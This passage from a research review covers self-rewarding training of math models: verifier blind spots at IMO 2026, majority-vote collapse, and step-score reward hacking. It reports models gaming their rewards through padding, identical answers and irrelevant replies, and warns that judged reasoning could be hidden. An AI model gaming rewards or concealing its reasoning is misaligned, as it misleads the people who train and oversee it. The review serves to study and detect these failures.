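One of the accepted proofs got 0 from the jury because it wrongly assumed that the columns of an arrangement could be reordered freely. The trained models and the original model had each approved it eight times out of eight. SU-01 made the same kind of mistake on the last problem of IMO 2025.

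The system also entered IMO 2026 officially, and the graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal line. Its own verifier had estimated about 32. The difference came entirely from two hard problems, on which the graders gave one point each and the verifier gave about four in total. The jury of other companies' models later graded the same proofs and also gave about 32. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot that the models share. If they are right, the perfect record in the table above may also include errors that the jury missed.

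## How self-judged training goes wrong and how to detect it

Moshkov and colleagues suspected that their verifier had a blind spot, which made it slightly too generous at IMO 2026. A blind spot does more harm in training, because the model is trained to imitate every flawed solution that the judge accepts. Self-judged training can also fail because the model learns to agree with itself instead of solving problems, or because it learns to write steps that score well but don't help solve the problem.

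### Mistakes that the judge shares with the writer

Suppose a model has learned the false rule that x² can always be replaced with 2x. It applies the rule when writing a solution and accepts it when judging one. It may even score the false step above a correct one, in which case training reinforces the error. Because the model's solutions and judgments agree, only a check from outside the loop would reveal the problem.

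However, some uncorrected errors don't come from false beliefs. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. One model left "The answer is 3" uncorrected in its own reply to the question of what 1 + 1 is, but corrected the same sentence when the user wrote it.

Tsui calls this gap the *self-correction blind spot* and measures it as

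1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 20% of the time in the first condition and 80% in the second, its blind spot is 75%. The average blind spot across 14 models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. The test material ranged from trivial questions to wrong solutions from PRM800K.

The blind spot probably comes from the training data. In several common fine-tuning datasets, the typical example contains no words that might introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples shrank it by 76%. Over 98% of those examples weren't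 mathematical, so they presumably taught the model to check its work rather than more mathematics. Reasoning models already had little or no blind spot.

Every text in this benchmark contains an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to change a right answer. The blind spot also matters more for a model correcting itself mid-solution than for a self-rewarding judge. A judge usually reads the solution in its prompt, which is closer to the condition in which the models did well.

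A smaller test in the same paper is more worrying for self-rewarding. Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and presented them to the same models as if the user had made them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, even though the text no longer appeared to be their own. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on how many errors the models could have caught in their own text. These errors were probably harder than average, since the models had already overlooked them once, but they are also the errors that a self-judging loop most needs to catch.

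The damage from such mistakes depends partly on whether they follow a pattern. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* starts from the fact that each training update combines many problems. Unrelated errors by the judge push the model's parameters in different directions and largely cancel out, but errors add up if the judge makes the same kind on every problem.

To test this, the researchers took correct labels for answers by Qwen3-1.7B-Base and flipped some of them, either at random or by a rule that marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect answers right. They then estimated how closely the direction of the resulting update would match that of an update from correct labels. A value of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means that training moves the model the wrong way.

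| Share of labels flipped | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

(Estimates can exceed 1 through sampling error.)

A judge that agrees with humans 80% of the time could therefore be almost harmless or nearly useless for training. Reading the disagreements for a pattern, such as a preference for long steps or a tendency to overlook missing cases, can help distinguish the two.

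### When the reward rises and accuracy falls

The simplest self-generated reward for mathematics doesn't need a judge. The model answers each problem many times, and the program treats the most frequent final answer as correct. Answers that match it get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.

Suppose the model answers the earlier problem, x² + 3x = 18, eight times, giving 3.6 five times and the correct answer, 3, three times. One common form of reinforcement learning compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other seven.

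| Answer | Times given | Training signal, majority vote | Training signal, known answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 (wrong) | 5 | 1 − 4/7 = +0.43 | 0 − 3/7 = −0.43 |
| 3 (right) | 3 | 0 − 5/7 = −0.71 | 1 − 2/7 = +0.71 |

The two rewards are identical when the majority is right, but they conflict when it is wrong, as it is here. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) argues formally that training on majority votes keeps raising the probability of the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

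The method can work well for a while. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose accuracy on competition problems peaked at roughly double its starting value. When they trained on problems from MATH or past AIME competitions, the method did about as well as training on known answers.

This is surprising, since a vote adds no information about a problem beyond what the model's own answers already contain. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* attributes this to models learning from other problems. With 64 or more problems in an update, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, but the researchers estimated that the update would still make correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

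However, training on majority votes improved the model less than training on known answers, especially when accuracy was measured by voting. After 20 updates, the accuracy of a single answer from Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH problems had risen by 23.7 points with majority-vote training and 26.2 with known answers. The accuracy of a vote over 64 answers had risen by 2.6 points with majority-vote training and 9.9 with known answers. Majority-vote training had mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting.

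Longer training can destroy the gains. Shafayat and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 competition problems, with 32 answers per problem. Accuracy on three other problem sets peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell, while a model trained on known answers kept improving. At 16 problems per update, the decline began before the model had seen every problem once. After 1,200 updates, the model answered every problem with 1, surrounded by incoherent words. This earned the maximum reward, because identical answers always match the majority.

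Two signs of the collapse were visible without known answers. The reward jumped suddenly, and so did the measured distance between the trained model and the original. Both jumps came as accuracy began to fall, so they didn't give early warning. The training had included a small penalty for moving away from the original model, which evidently wasn't enough to prevent the collapse.

Reading a few solutions may not reveal a collapse. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), models trained on majority votes collapsed by putting a wrong but consistent answer in the answer box, while the reasoning before it stayed largely orderly. Their scores on coding and general-knowledge tests also hardly changed. Checking whether unrelated problems have started to get the same answer would help detect this kind of collapse.

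Shafayat and colleagues tried several remedies:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small labelled set. One percent of the DAPO problems, or about 170, was enough to find a point close to the peak on the other sets too.
- They took the majority votes from the original model and kept them fixed, so that the model couldn't change its own labels by becoming more uniform. Training was stable and reached similar accuracy.
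- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. The model didn't collapse in three passes through the data, even when they picked the easy problems by how often the model agreed with itself, which needs no known answers.

The evidence on fixed labels is mixed. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* reports that fixed labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but recovered much less of the update that correct labels would have produced. Fixed labels may thus trade some learning for stability. On the easy problems, the reward soon reached about 0.9, which left the model little to exploit or to learn.

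These remedies may only delay the collapse. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) concludes that every reward based on a model's agreement with itself or its confidence eventually fails, whatever the training settings, because such rewards amplify what the model already prefers. The more optimistic results in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* don't contradict this, because its main runs covered about 5,000 problems, fewer than the model in the DAPO experiment had seen when its accuracy peaked. Over the nine updates it examined most closely, the errors were already adding up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

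None of these experiments used a judge that compares steps. A model can't earn a high reward from such a judge just by producing identical final answers, but the judge has its own biases, and over hundreds of updates the model could learn to exploit those instead.

### Models that are too weak to teach themselves

A majority vote is a useful training signal only if the model is right often enough. Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025, *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*) trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, rewarding them for matching known answers, for matching the majority vote, or for confidence in their own text. The table shows accuracy on MATH500. The last column shows results for the majority vote combined with their own remedy.

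| Parameters | Untrained | Known answers | Majority vote | Confidence | Vote with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.4% | 33.8% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 32.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 3.8% | 57.4% | 53.6% | 47.0% | 54.2% |
| 3 billion | 54.2% | 64.4% | 63.8% | 59.6% | 64.4% |
| 7 billion | 58.2% | 73.8% | 73.6% | 72.2% | 74.0% |

Training on majority-vote answers worked nearly as well as training on known answers for the largest model, but it severely harmed the smallest. Early in training, the smallest model often gave no correct answer in any of its attempts at a problem, so whichever answer won the vote was wrong. Accuracy also fell as the researchers added harder problems to the training set.

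A model's starting benchmark score is a poor guide to whether it is too weak for self-judged training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had the lowest starting score on MATH500 but learned well. Its score was probably low because it couldn't yet present its answers in the expected form, since it solved 55% of GSM8K problems, twice as many as the smallest model. A better test would be to sample several answers to each of a few hundred labelled problems and count how often the majority answer is right.

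The remedy sorts the training problems into five difficulty levels and starts with the easiest. It ignores any problem on which no two answers agree, and adds easier problems written by a language model. Roy and colleagues saw no collapse at any size. The method still doesn't use known answers, but it relies on outside information about difficulty.

Results for the confidence reward show why testing on one benchmark isn't enough. The reward raised accuracy on MATH500 at the three larger model sizes, but lowered accuracy on GSM8K at every size, from 73.3% to 26.6% for the 3-billion-parameter model.

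How weak a model is depends on more than its size. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on eight mathematics problems with known answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept improving on them for about 300 updates and gained 29.7 points on MATH500. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is twice as large, got nearly its maximum reward after 55 updates, apparently by memorising the problems, and gained only 10.8 points.

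The researchers found that *faithfulness*, meaning how well the steps of a solution support its final answer, helped predict such failures before training, while the variety of a model's answers did not. The models that memorised tended to reach right answers through steps that didn't justify them. A model can therefore have good final answers and still be a bad candidate for self-training, which is a further reason to look at steps.

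Fine-tuning a Llama base model on explicit reasoning improved its faithfulness and its later learning, including learning from self-generated rewards, while fine-tuning it on finished solutions to the same problems did not. Further training on mathematical text strengthened the benefit. A model may therefore need a good deal of training on outside data before it can learn from its own rewards.

### Asking a different model

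An obvious response to shared errors is to replace pure self-judgement with scoring by a different model. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) does this by having a second model read the answer and recording how probable that model finds each word fragment. More probable text earns a higher reward, and the second model doesn't have to give a verdict.

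If the second model gives three fragments probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, their natural logarithms are −0.69, −0.22 and −2.30. The average, −1.07, is the reward for the answer. In the main experiments, each fragment has its own reward, so training can act on the part of an answer to which the second model gave a low probability.

The researchers trained small models to follow general instructions and had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the models' answers from before and after training. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the writer, the results varied with the second model as follows.

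| Second model | Win rate against the untrained writer |
|---|---|
| A Gemma model from Google | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B itself | 63.0% |
| A network with random weights | 55.8% |

The Gemma model, which was different from the writer and stronger, gave a better reward than the writer itself. This may be due more to its strength than to its independence, because it was also much larger. Even a network with random weights produced a win rate above 50%, so some of the gain in all three cases may have nothing to do with judgement.

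Gorbett and Shirazi didn't test their method on mathematics, where it has a clear weakness because it measures whether a step is expected, not whether it is true. An unusual but valid substitution would lower the reward, and a common mistake might raise it. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that the writer could drift towards the second model's style in longer training. Using a different model also doesn't guarantee different mistakes, as the jury's grading of the IMO 2026 proofs suggested.

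### How models exploit step scores

Training on step scores requires a rule for turning them into rewards, and a bad rule can make even accurate scores harmful. The usual rule in reinforcement learning is to add up the scores. In the invented example below, scores run from −1 to 1, and the padding is five restatements of the problem, each scoring 0.9.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
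| Sound | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Sound, padded | The same, plus five of 0.9 | 7.1 | 0.8 |
| Flawed, padded | 0.9, −0.8, 0.9, plus five of 0.9 | 5.5 | −0.8 |
| First step only | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, a padded solution with an error can beat a sound one without padding. Taking the minimum score instead removes the reward for padding, because extra easy steps can't make up for a bad one. But it still favours stopping after one good step, which one of Gadetsky and colleagues' policies did.

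The sum also distributes credit badly within a solution. Each step normally gets credit for its own score and all the scores after it, since it may have made the later steps possible. *Stop Summation* proposes PURE, which gives the worst step's score to every step up to and including that one, and nothing to later steps. The two rules assign the following credit to the steps of an unpadded flawed solution, before the program subtracts the average credit of other solutions.

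| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, sound | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| 2, wrong | −0.8 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| 3, follows from step 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Summing the step scores gives the wrong step positive credit because a well-scored step follows it. Taking the minimum correctly penalises the wrong step, but also penalises the sound opening, as whole-answer grading does.

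PURE approximates the minimum by giving each score a weight and then adding the weighted scores as usual:

r*ᵢ = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

Here rᵢ is the score of step i, and the sum in the denominator covers all the steps. T is a small positive number, 0.1 in the experiments. Lower scores get greater weights, so the worst step dominates. In the example, steps 1 and 3 keep almost none of their scores, and step 2 keeps nearly all of its −0.8.

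The researchers tested both rules with a process reward model that they had trained on human labels, so the experiment tests step rewards, not self-judgement. With the sum, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed after 25 updates. The model learned to write introductory remarks about how to approach a problem, which scored well, instead of solving it. By update 80, its average over five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. With the minimum, the model trained stably for over 200 updates and reached about 49%.

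At update 270, the model began exploiting the judge in another way, by writing irrelevant replies such as "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The judge reads steps in order, without access to what follows, so it gave these replies high scores. As with majority votes, the sign was a sharp rise in reward while the share of correct answers fell.

Adding known answers for 10% of the problems kept the training stable and gave the best average, 53.3%. Nearly all of this model's gain came from the 40 problems of AMC 2023, where its score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%, which makes the gain less convincing. Its average gain on the other four sets was 0.6 points. Two other models gained 2 and 3 points overall. Gadetsky and colleagues later found that the same share of known answers didn't reliably prevent reward hacking, so 10% isn't a safe general rule.

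Training with known answers doesn't prevent every kind of collapse. When the PURE researchers doubled the weight of the step scores, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The first ones appeared at update 361, and training had collapsed by update 365. The researchers tried giving such solutions no reward, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways that their test for repetition missed. They saved a copy of the model only every 50 updates, so a collapse this fast could start and finish between two saved copies.

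### Pressure on readable reasoning

Rewarding steps can also change the text that people may want to read to find out how a model reached its answer. If the judge penalises visible mistakes and doubts, the model might learn to hide them instead of reasoning better. One precaution is to show the judge only the solution written for the reader, not the model's private reasoning. Steps can still be rewarded if they belong to a written proof, where clear and correct presentation is part of the task. Step-level training is much harder to defend if the judge scores the private reasoning itself.

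### A checklist for claimed successes

Most of these failures are invisible in the reward that the model is trained to increase. The following checks would expose many of them.

- Test the judge on steps that people have labelled and that played no part in its training. Include steps from the latest version of the writer, because its steps and its errors can change during training.
- Report accuracy separately for right and wrong solutions. An overall figure can hide a judge that approves nearly everything. Measuring the share of wrong solutions caught to within five percentage points takes up to about 400 wrong solutions.
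- Give the baselines equal computation. For a loop that compares candidate steps, the fair alternatives include a majority vote, or ordinary training on more solutions, at the same total cost. Include a control with random rewards as well.
- Repeat the training with several random seeds. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, the advantage of known answers over majority votes after 10 updates was smaller than the spread between runs that used the same reward. The size of the test matters too. A score of 75% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 1.9 points, and a score of 60% on 40 problems has one of about 7.7.
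- Train for longer than the result seems to need, and test often. The PURE model looked healthy at update 250, and the majority-vote model on DAPO was still improving at update 300. Three rounds of self-rewarding are too few to rule out a later decline.
- Try a second model family. Qwen models have improved even with random rewards, so a gain that appears only in Qwen is weak evidence that the judge's verdicts caused it. Rahman, Shen and colleagues found that Llama models often failed under conditions in which Qwen models learned well, probably because they had seen less mathematics before the experiment began.
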